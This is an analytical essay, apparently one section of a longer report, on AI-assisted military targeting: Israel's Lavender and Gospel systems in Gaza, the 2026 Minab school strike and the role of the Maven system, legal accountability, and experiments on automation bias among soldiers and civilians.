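The evidence favours the officers' account of the ratings. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as Colonel Yoav, described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that they had used the machine in Gaza in May 2021. He spoke before the war and was not responding to any controversy. But he did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final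 decisions. Sources later told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people, though some of them may also have spoken to +972.

The military's account of the Gospel seems to have become more cautious. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) paraphrases the military as saying in December 2023 that it was using AI to select many targets in real time. The military now says the tools neither select nor generate targets. The earlier wording may be the reporter's, so this is at most weak evidence of a change.

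The claim that officers could skip the independent check has less support. It rests on testimony, and no one has published the order. The officers had little obvious reason to invent a story that incriminates them, and several of them agree on the main points, but they disagree about timing. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another said that the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks into the war, when its brigades entered Gaza. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants ended at about the time the army approved automatic use of the lists, and the figure of 37,000 matters much less than most coverage has assumed. The two officers may have seen different parts of the operation.

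Casualty figures cannot establish Lavender's role in the bombing. UN data for the first month show 6,120 dead from just 1,340 families, which fits the claim that the army bombed people at home. But in the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army called power targets, such as high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that the army hit these to put pressure on civilians. These strikes did not depend on Lavender's scores and came before the reported approval of its lists.

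The army's records of dead militants are not a reliable check either. +972 and Local Call later reported, according to a summary by Common Dreams, that a battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded all of them as terrorists. An officer from the unit said all but two had been unarmed.

An analyst at the defence think tank RUSI concluded in mid-2024 that outsiders could not fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. Even so, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A December 2024 New York Times investigation, cited in Dorsey's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), supports +972's reporting of looser limits on civilian harm. It reported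 that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians.

The legal research of 2025 and 2026 adds less evidence than its volume suggests. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats the reported use of Lavender and Where's Daddy as an illustration, and other lawyers also start from the reporting. The military's October 2026 update contains no figures either. The most useful figure would be how often analysts rejected a suggestion from the Gospel or a person listed in Lavender. A substantial rejection rate would support the military's account of independent review, while a rate near zero during the first weeks would support B.'s account.

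### One setting, thousands of cases

If the officers are right, the most important decisions came before any individual review, including the choice of the score at which a person became a target. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that when it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

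In a hypothetical example, 20,000 people score 80 or more, and 18,000 of them are fighters. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds another 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 are fighters. Fighters still make up 80% of the whole list, but only 60% of the new names. With any useful score, people with lower scores are less likely to be fighters, so lowering the threshold adds names that are more often wrong. A reviewer who sees one name at a time, without the score or the current threshold, cannot tell that the new names are more likely to be mistakes.

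An even earlier choice was whose data to train Lavender on. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he considered civilians. Lavender would then have learned to treat their patterns of communication as signs of militancy, which reviewers could not correct by listening to a target's voice.

Relatively junior officers could also make choices with large effects. One said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought it had been a serious decision. In one day, and as a routine step in the procedure, he had made a choice that might lead to 1,200 bombings.

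Reviewers had some power to reject targets, and a rejection presumably spared that house, at least for the time being. But an officer called C. said that when an attack fell through, the staff went straight to the next target, with another 36,000 waiting. Individual refusals could not change the threshold or slow the campaign. Incentives also discouraged refusals. A member of the army's target division told +972 Magazine (2023) that his superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated and that there was "no time to delve deep into the target".

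Setting a threshold in advance can be a form of human control, and sometimes a better one than thousands of separate judgments by tired people. A senior officer with good data and legal advice could choose a strict threshold, record the reasons and apply it consistently. The officer would need to know how the error rate changes with the threshold, and someone would still have to check each case for facts the score leaves out. In B.'s account, people lowered the threshold because they had run out of targets, and the check of each case ignored almost everything that distinguishes a fighter from a civilian.

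### Can a number settle proportionality?

The limits on civilian deaths raise a similar problem. Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, but a fixed limit for a whole category of targets does not vary with the advantage of each strike. With a limit of 20, a strike on a cook who once trained with Hamas is allowed to kill as many civilians as a strike on a fighter about to launch a rocket, if both men count as junior operatives.

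Dorsey therefore argues that proportionality cannot be calculated in advance. A commander must judge each attack in its circumstances and in good faith, and this is meant to be difficult. She also expects a number to influence the people who use it. They may anchor on it, adjusting too little from the first figure they see, so that 14 deaths seem acceptable because the limit is 15. Software makes this worse by producing many estimates quickly. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, add that treating such systems as only aids hides their growing role in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can leave people out of legally significant decisions.

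The reply is that armed forces used casualty thresholds long before Lavender, and for a different purpose. The American version, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, determined who had to approve a strike. A more senior officer had to decide if estimated civilian casualties were above the value; otherwise a lower-ranking commander could, but still had to obey the law. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, said that the value was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. Gersten had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

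This reply is sound but incomplete. A threshold that refers hard cases to senior officers can increase human judgment, and a threshold of zero does so whenever planners expect even one civilian death. A limit of 20 for junior operatives has the opposite effect, because few family homes hold more than 20 civilians, so few cases would reach a senior officer. Human judgment then depends on whether anyone still weighed the cases below the limit, and the testimony suggests that often nobody did. The sources said there was no case-by-case weighing for junior targets, and B. recalled that when the limit fell to five, "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". In his account, the limit alone decided whether a strike could go ahead. The military insists that it weighed each strike separately.

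The count of expected civilian deaths may also have been unreliable. The sources for the 2023 investigation said the army had files on most potential targets, including homes, that stated how many civilians an attack would probably kill. But B. said that in the first week they "didn't really count people" in each house, because they could not tell who was at home. If B. is right, officers applied a precise limit on civilian deaths using a guess at how many people were in the house.

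A casualty limit also does not account for the duty to take precautions. Before asking whether ten deaths would be excessive, a planner has to ask whether a different time, place or weapon would avoid them. As the officers describe it, Where's Daddy led the army to strike when the target's family was likely to be home too. They said the army chose homes because people were easier to find there, and three of them said it used only unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones. The military replies that it chooses munitions with civilians in mind and that most of those it used were precision-guided. A strike could fall within the limit and still be unlawful if the army could feasibly have hit the same person alone on the road.

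These questions also affect who should answer for a wrongful strike. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) uses Gaza to argue that AI decision support is opening a dangerous gap in accountability. It calls for courts to adapt two existing doctrines, command responsibility and accessory liability, instead of adopting strict liability. Preset limits on civilian deaths could make part of the courts' task easier. A 20-second review may leave little evidence of what the reviewer knew, but an order that allows 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative has an author and a date. A court that obtained such an order could ask the person who issued it what military advantage justified that number, and whether anyone had to reconsider it before each strike.

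## The strike on the Minab school in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than a hundred children. The school used a building that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had been in American databases as a military site for years, whereas in Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly used software to add thousands of new names to their target lists. People disagree about why nobody removed the building from the databases before the war.

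The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American officials have acknowledged very little on the record. They have confirmed that an inquiry exists, and a CNN report from July quotes President Trump conceding that "it is possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake led to the strike (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The public knows about the findings only through unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times. Outsiders have inferred the rest from satellite images, missile fragments and the military's usual procedures.

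### A naval building becomes a school

Satellite images show the building's conversion into a school. Between 2013 and 2016, a new fence separated the building from the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened, according to *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis by a retired Army lawyer that draws on the New York Times's reporting. A sports field was laid out on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

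*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, relays in detail a Bloomberg investigation published in September. According to the newsletter, Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances were in place by 2017 and that a 2018 image showed a football pitch and playground markings. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) gives the same outline. The school had also had an online presence for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

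The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If that figure is exact, the pictures date from about 2019, after the walls and the playground had appeared. They may therefore have shown a school while the database entry still described a naval building. This inference suggests that newer pictures alone might not have prevented the mistake. Even pictures of a school would have satisfied a reviewer who checked only that a building stood at the coordinates.

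### The 2019 note and the later reviews

In 2019 one analyst recorded that the naval facility seemed to have become a school, officials told the Los Angeles Times. But the analyst used a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the commanders never received the information.

The Decoder's summary of the same story reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, is replacing it with an automated system called MARS, but is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Outdated target data had also been a problem in earlier wars. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target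 data was 10 or 20 years old. When reporters asked about these flaws, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of the agency's analysts.

Analysts reviewed the Minab site several more times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. No one has publicly explained why. The analysts may have been checking something narrower, such as whether the naval base was still active, or may have noticed the school and assumed that someone else had recorded it. In either case, they were working in peacetime, years before Centcom had to prepare for the first day of bombing.

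### From the database to the strike

Centcom received the DIA's description of the building as part of the base, and its officers reportedly drew up the coordinates without checking whether the description was still true. According to Cohen's sources, the databases contained warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

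These sources do not say whether the commanders dismissed a warning on the Minab entry or cleared a batch of old entries together. If they cleared a batch, perhaps nobody considered Minab on its own in the final days.

Two further checks might have caught the error. One is vetting, which American doctrine makes optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting. The other is a final review, which staff normally carry out in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks wrong, they can ask for software to compare old and new images of the site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes this review, but its sources did not know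 whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that an order for an extensive assault left staff far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Using the Maven Smart System, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes, which had once taken hours. Some Centcom personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no flag for Minab.

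American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 that morning, local time. Amnesty International cites the provincial governor as saying that the school was hit an hour later, while Orenstein puts it between about 10.00 and 10.45. Between 170 and 264 pupils were inside, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Bloomberg counts two Tomahawk cruise missiles and Orenstein three. According to Orenstein, the principal moved children to a prayer room after the first explosion and asked their parents by phone to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

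The evidence that the missiles were American is strong even without the inquiry. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk striking the naval facility next door on the same day, and experts who examined pictures of fragments from the school found that the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

### How many people died

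Estimates of the total vary by about thirty, and estimates of the number of children by almost fifty. The table includes the figure from Bloomberg's investigation, as reported in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), and the figure from a letter by 25 Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

| Source | Month in 2026 | Total dead | Children |
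|---|---|---|---|
| Torpey, citing Bloomberg | September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| O'Connor | November | 156 | 120 |
| Orenstein | March | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| Senators' letter | July | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | July | 182 | 168 |

The Iranian total counts 168 children and 14 adults. But *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) gives 168 as the total number of dead, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. That would explain most of the gap between the Iranian count of children and other counts.

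Iran Prism, an anonymous website that accuses the Iranian government of inflating casualties, gives a much lower number. It reports that the rights group Hengaw had confirmed only 58 named victims after three weeks. That count is a minimum because it includes only confirmed names, and names were hard to confirm because the authorities had shut down the internet on the day of the strike. Airwars later documented the victims' names and ages from public sources, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren alone above 100.

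### Was AI to blame?

Suspicion first fell on Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, because Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarrelled publicly just before the war. Defense One (2026) objected that Claude was only one component of a much larger system. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but there is no public evidence that it proposed the school. The building was already in the database, so it could have been targeted without Claude suggesting it.

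Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, argued in March, with good reason, that people had caused the disaster. The compound was a fixed site, probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades and that its lawyers had examined. Commanders mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts missed or failed to record the changes in the images, and they missed a school that an internet search would have found. Software is good at this kind of search, so on this view the military used too little AI in Minab.

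The history of such mistakes supports them. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Crootof, a law professor, mainly criticizes how the Pentagon chooses targets, but she also argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and makes people more confident in the results.

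The best evidence for the opposing explanation came six months later from Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in the inquiry who listed overreliance on AI among a series of preventable failures. This explanation could hold even if Maven did not choose the school. Every target database contains old entries, and armed forces have human reviewers partly to catch them. If commanders cut the review from hours to minutes because the software makes this possible, and the remaining reviewers assume that the software has checked the age of the data, an old entry reaches the commander without anyone having examined it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls this habit "cognitive outsourcing". Orenstein suggests that Maven may have "laundered" an old error, because a label copied into a modern system looks like a new finding.

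The staff who expected a flag from Maven seem to have been reassured when none appeared, which is an unusual form of automation bias. The software can fail to raise an alert because it checked the data and found nothing wrong, or because it never checked. The Patriot software had similarly treated an unanswered query as evidence.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may well describe the division of work correctly, but it also means that Palantir did not consider itself responsible for a check that some of its users thought the software was performing.

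### What each explanation predicts

Analysts looked at the site several times between 2019 and the war without correcting the database. Those reviews were unhurried, so Maven's speed cannot explain the failure, which is consistent with stale data and human error being enough to explain the strike. More time in February would also have done little good if reviewers had spent it rereading the same entry.

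If haste and reliance on Maven were decisive, investigators should find that a normally effective check was missing or cut short. There is evidence of this too, since the databases contained warnings and commanders went ahead regardless. The warnings reportedly covered other targets as well, so if this explanation is right, there should be more errors among the strikes that went ahead despite a warning. Nobody outside the military can test this without the list of targets and the results of the strikes.

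The two explanations are compatible. Old data and poor record-keeping explain why the entry was wrong, and the hurried review helps to explain why the wrong entry led to a strike. If someone had copied the 2019 note into the database, the school would have come off the list however fast the staff worked. Even with the wrong entry, the school would probably have been safe if commanders had held every target with old intelligence until someone rechecked it.

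The officials' accounts still conflict on whether a slower review would have found the school. Reviews in earlier years failed, which suggests that a slower one might have failed too. But no one has reported that those reviewers were responding to a warning that the data was too old to trust. A person with that warning and an hour to spare would have needed only to look at the playground to identify the school. On balance, the accounts support the view that haste removed a real chance of catching the error. The evidence that Maven caused the haste is weaker, because commanders set the pace and the software made it possible to keep up.

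Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, has made comments that support both sides. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and described targeting as a career that withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He had struggled to find people for these jobs as early as 2017. In Albergotti's article, he also warned of "short-circuiting critical human review" by relying too much on machines. The shortage of trained targeteers may be one cause of that reliance, since it gives a force a strong reason to use software.

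### The unlinked note and the bypassed warning

The 2019 note and the warnings about old intelligence were both chances to save the school, but control failed in different ways.

Given the note, the strike completely fails the test of knowledge. Someone in the organisation knew about the school, but the person who approved the strike could not have found out from the target record. Something similar happened to the old note about the driller in the invented example of the drilling yard. Extra time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to look outside the record. The commander could have refused the strike but had no reason to, and so far as is known, the analyst who did have a reason could not put a hold on the target. In the terms of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the targeting process did not track the building's use.

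Responsibility for the unlinked note is spread over years. The analyst made a correct observation and recorded it. Other people chose not to connect the tools, postponed the new database or reviewed the site without changing the entry, and each could reasonably blame someone else. An official told Cohen that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers. That may be true, but it makes it unlikely that any one person will be held accountable for them.

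Commanders received warnings that the data were unreliable. The warnings did not identify the building as a school, but they were enough to justify a closer look. Time was short largely because the United States had chosen when to attack, and the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Amoroso and colleagues attribute this kind of time shortage to superiors, not to the enemy. Commanders could also have refused to proceed and put the doubtful targets on hold. That would have delayed some strikes on sites that could not move, although it might have reduced the surprise of the first day.

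In this respect, people had control and used it badly. A senior person accepted a known risk, and that decision should be far easier to trace than a missing link between two databases. If the reports are right, an investigator could ask who approved the strikes despite the warnings, what they thought the warnings meant, and whether they considered each target individually.

These problems need different remedies. Connecting the databases would have brought the note to the reviewers but would not have stopped a commander from overriding it. Rules that make it harder to approve a target with old data would have addressed the warning, but they could have revealed the school only if the extra check looked at the right evidence.

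### Was the strike lawful?

Most lawyers who have written about Minab think the United States probably broke the law by failing to take precautions. Proportionality is less relevant, because planners who believed they were hitting an empty naval building had no civilian deaths to weigh. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) makes this point and concludes that the attack "almost certainly" violated the duty to take precautions. Orenstein adds that the target was a fixed building in a place where the United States could easily get images, and that unclassified pictures showed its civilian use. These facts are hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

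By a rough calculation, ten people could have checked the first day's 1,000 targets in about two working days, and the planners had weeks. This assumes that every target carried a warning about old data and that a person needed ten minutes to compare each one with a recent image and a public map, for a total of about 167 hours. Such a quick check would miss a clinic hidden in a barracks, but it could have identified the school, which had a painted playground and an internet presence.

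Whether anyone committed a war crime is a much harder question. Orenstein wrote in March that the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, requires intent and knowledge, and that a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of that standard. Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes, but only if they knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Orenstein thought such liability unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders about the wrong classification. He thought the more realistic charge was dereliction of duty under American military law, which requires only negligence. Even then, prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular member of the armed forces.

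Cohen's July report about the bypassed warnings changes this assessment somewhat. The warnings were about the age of the data and didn't identify the building as a school, so they probably don't satisfy Orenstein's condition for command responsibility. But the report strengthens a charge of dereliction, because it points to identifiable people who had a reason to check and decided not to.

Other analyses set a lower threshold for a war crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of recklessness or even intent, and that the failure here was so obvious that the targeteers would find it difficult to deny accepting the risk. This argument is more persuasive for anyone who saw the warnings, but it seems too quick for reviewers who never saw the 2019 note and believed the entry. Another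 analysis, in Lawfare, also allows for a war crime if individuals were reckless enough, and it raises the question of whether the military had kept its no-strike lists up to date.

Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath and called for the attack to be investigated as a war crime. It wanted investigators to determine whether those responsible should have known that the school would be full before midday. Amnesty International (2026) also called for a war-crimes investigation into a possibly reckless attack. In September, UN-backed experts cited possible American war crimes in Iran, according to a headline in the New Indian Express. Erfan's newsletter describes the UN finding as a likely war crime, but "possible" is the safer reading.

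Iran also had duties. Boothby's article raises the question of why the authorities would place a school beside a military base, and Amnesty International called on them to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Even if Iran failed in these duties, the United States still had a duty to verify its targets. The fence and separate entrances made the school easier to tell apart from the base.

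The debate continued in November, when *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) re-examined the available evidence on whether the strike broke the laws of war. Just Security published *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026) a day later.

### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. But Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which pointed to an American strike. By 12 March the military had opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

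Commanders did not order the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One blamed "damage control", because a DIA assessment the year before had contradicted Trump's claims about American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. An American official said instead that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and had to be separate from any agency with a role in the strike. That explanation is partly persuasive, since the DIA supplied the wrong description of the building, but it does not explain why Centcom then restricted what investigators learned in interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

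The investigating officer, a general from outside Centcom, submitted a report in April. On 19 May Centcom's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) noted that in July the administration had still not directly accepted blame. An official attributed the delay to a need to examine the failures further. Trump said that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

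The 25 senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Cooper on 13 July. They asked for the full, unredacted investigation, an unclassified version for publication, a plan to prevent a similar strike and a briefing, all by 20 July. The findings were still secret four months after that deadline. The test of traceable responsibility has therefore still not been met for the public and the victims' families, even if a few officers know who bypassed the warnings.

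### More AI to check the intelligence

Most of the changes made public so far add software. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions to "re-review underlying intelligence", look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed, according to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation. Some targeting experts also want targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with anything odd sent to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a step in the same direction.

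These checks are well suited to catching the kind of error made at Minab. Software that compares a military label with a public map could have found this school, and it can check thousands of entries the same way. Palantir's addition of the checks undercuts any claim that they were beyond the technology, but it is not an admission that the earlier version was faulty.

The new functions can only use the data they receive, so they would not have found the 2019 note unless someone had connected the tool that held it. They also make it more reasonable for staff to assume that Maven has checked the intelligence, so a school that the software misses may get less human attention than before. A commander in a hurry could also bypass the new flags, just as the warnings in February were bypassed. No public account describes a new limit on approving targets with old data. Before the war, the Pentagon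 had also cut Centcom's civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks will make the same errors faster. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine decides. For Maven's new functions, that would mean counting how many old entries they catch, how many they miss and how often commanders overrule them, but Centcom has published none of these numbers.

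## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Before the Minab strike, some Centcom staff reportedly trusted the Maven Smart System to flag old intelligence. Psychologists have studied this kind of trust since the 1990s in research on automation bias, mostly with students, pilots and members of the public. Three experiments with military personnel, published in 2026, complicate the common fear that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. Israeli personnel trusted software less than human analysts. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong advice less often than civilians of the same age. Labels on a video had no clear effect on whether Australian cadets decided to shoot.

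A person can misuse a machine's advice in three ways:

- accepting wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission
- failing to notice something because the machine gave no alert, an error of omission
- rejecting good advice, known as algorithm aversion.

The Patriot crew that fired on the British Tornado made an error of commission. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, although Fogarty's investigation suggests the crew misread the computer's data rather than knowingly rejecting it.

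Most experiments measure whether people accept wrong advice. Omission errors are harder to study, because the researcher has to know what a person would have noticed without the machine. They may also matter more in targeting. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out competing hypotheses and shows the commander a single best target. A commander could examine that target carefully and still not learn that there had been other hypotheses.

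### Early experiments in flight simulators

In the late 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half without, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the aid failed, the students using it responded correctly much less often than those who relied only on their instruments.

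Because both groups faced the same events, the researchers could rule out general carelessness. *Automation*, a report on this line of research, concludes that the omission errors came from having the aid. It also finds that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly, so removing it would have prevented some mistakes and caused others.

Cummings and Guerlain later tested a simple interface for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight. They found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance and could lead to automation bias.

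### Military personnel who distrusted the software

The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

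This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to AI. But *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the University of Haifa's description of the project, presents it as a comparison between AI and human sources of target intelligence. That comparison does not test whether participants can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. A reviewer might approve fewer of the software's targets and still approve most of the wrong ones.

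The results also seem to conflict with reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza. Both could be true, because participants in a survey experiment don't have superiors shouting at them for more targets.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 81 officer cadets in Australia. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away and watched 12 short clips in which a stranger appeared, carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had labels imitating those of a computer-vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for the labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred them for the last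 27 cadets, but again found no significant effect.

A sample of 27 is too small to rule out a fairly large effect. The researchers estimated from their model that, when shown a blurred figure in military clothing with a rifle, cadets decided correctly about 70 per cent of the time without a label and 87 to 90 per cent of the time with one, whether the label was right or wrong. That difference may be due to chance, but a larger study might confirm it.

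The cadets ignored the labels but still made mistakes. In the clear clips, by the model's estimate, they decided correctly 94 per cent of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when that person held a camera, which means they shot about two-thirds of the people with cameras. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. Good labels are supposed to prevent such mistakes, but correct labels made no measurable difference.

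### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, a judgment they could check for themselves. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

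The researchers scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

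Changing an answer to follow correct advice is not a mistake, so these percentages alone do not measure automation bias. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made by those who knew least about AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them judge when to follow the advice.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see that the advice was wrong. They estimated that the cadets changed a right answer to follow the AI in 8.3 per cent of the rounds where its advice was wrong, and the civilians in 18.2 per cent.

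These figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the machine and so had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. If each group did as well in the test as in practice, the cadets abandoned about 11 per cent of their right answers when the machine contradicted them (8.3 ÷ 0.77), and the civilians about 35 per cent (18.2 ÷ 0.52). The test was harder than the practice, so the true figures may be higher.

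The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets. This is plausible, but other explanations are hard to rule out. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022, three years before the cadets, and acknowledge that AI tools became more familiar in between. The cadets were also much better at the task. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

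The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This figure is probably misleading, because only about half of the trials involved correct advice, and a rate of 44 per cent would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include every trial in which a cadet kept their first answer, even if it already agreed with the machine, so it is not good evidence of algorithm aversion.

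### A robot that disagreed at random

The most worrying results come from civilians who could not check the machine's advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a task presented as drone warfare, in which participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot that had told them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

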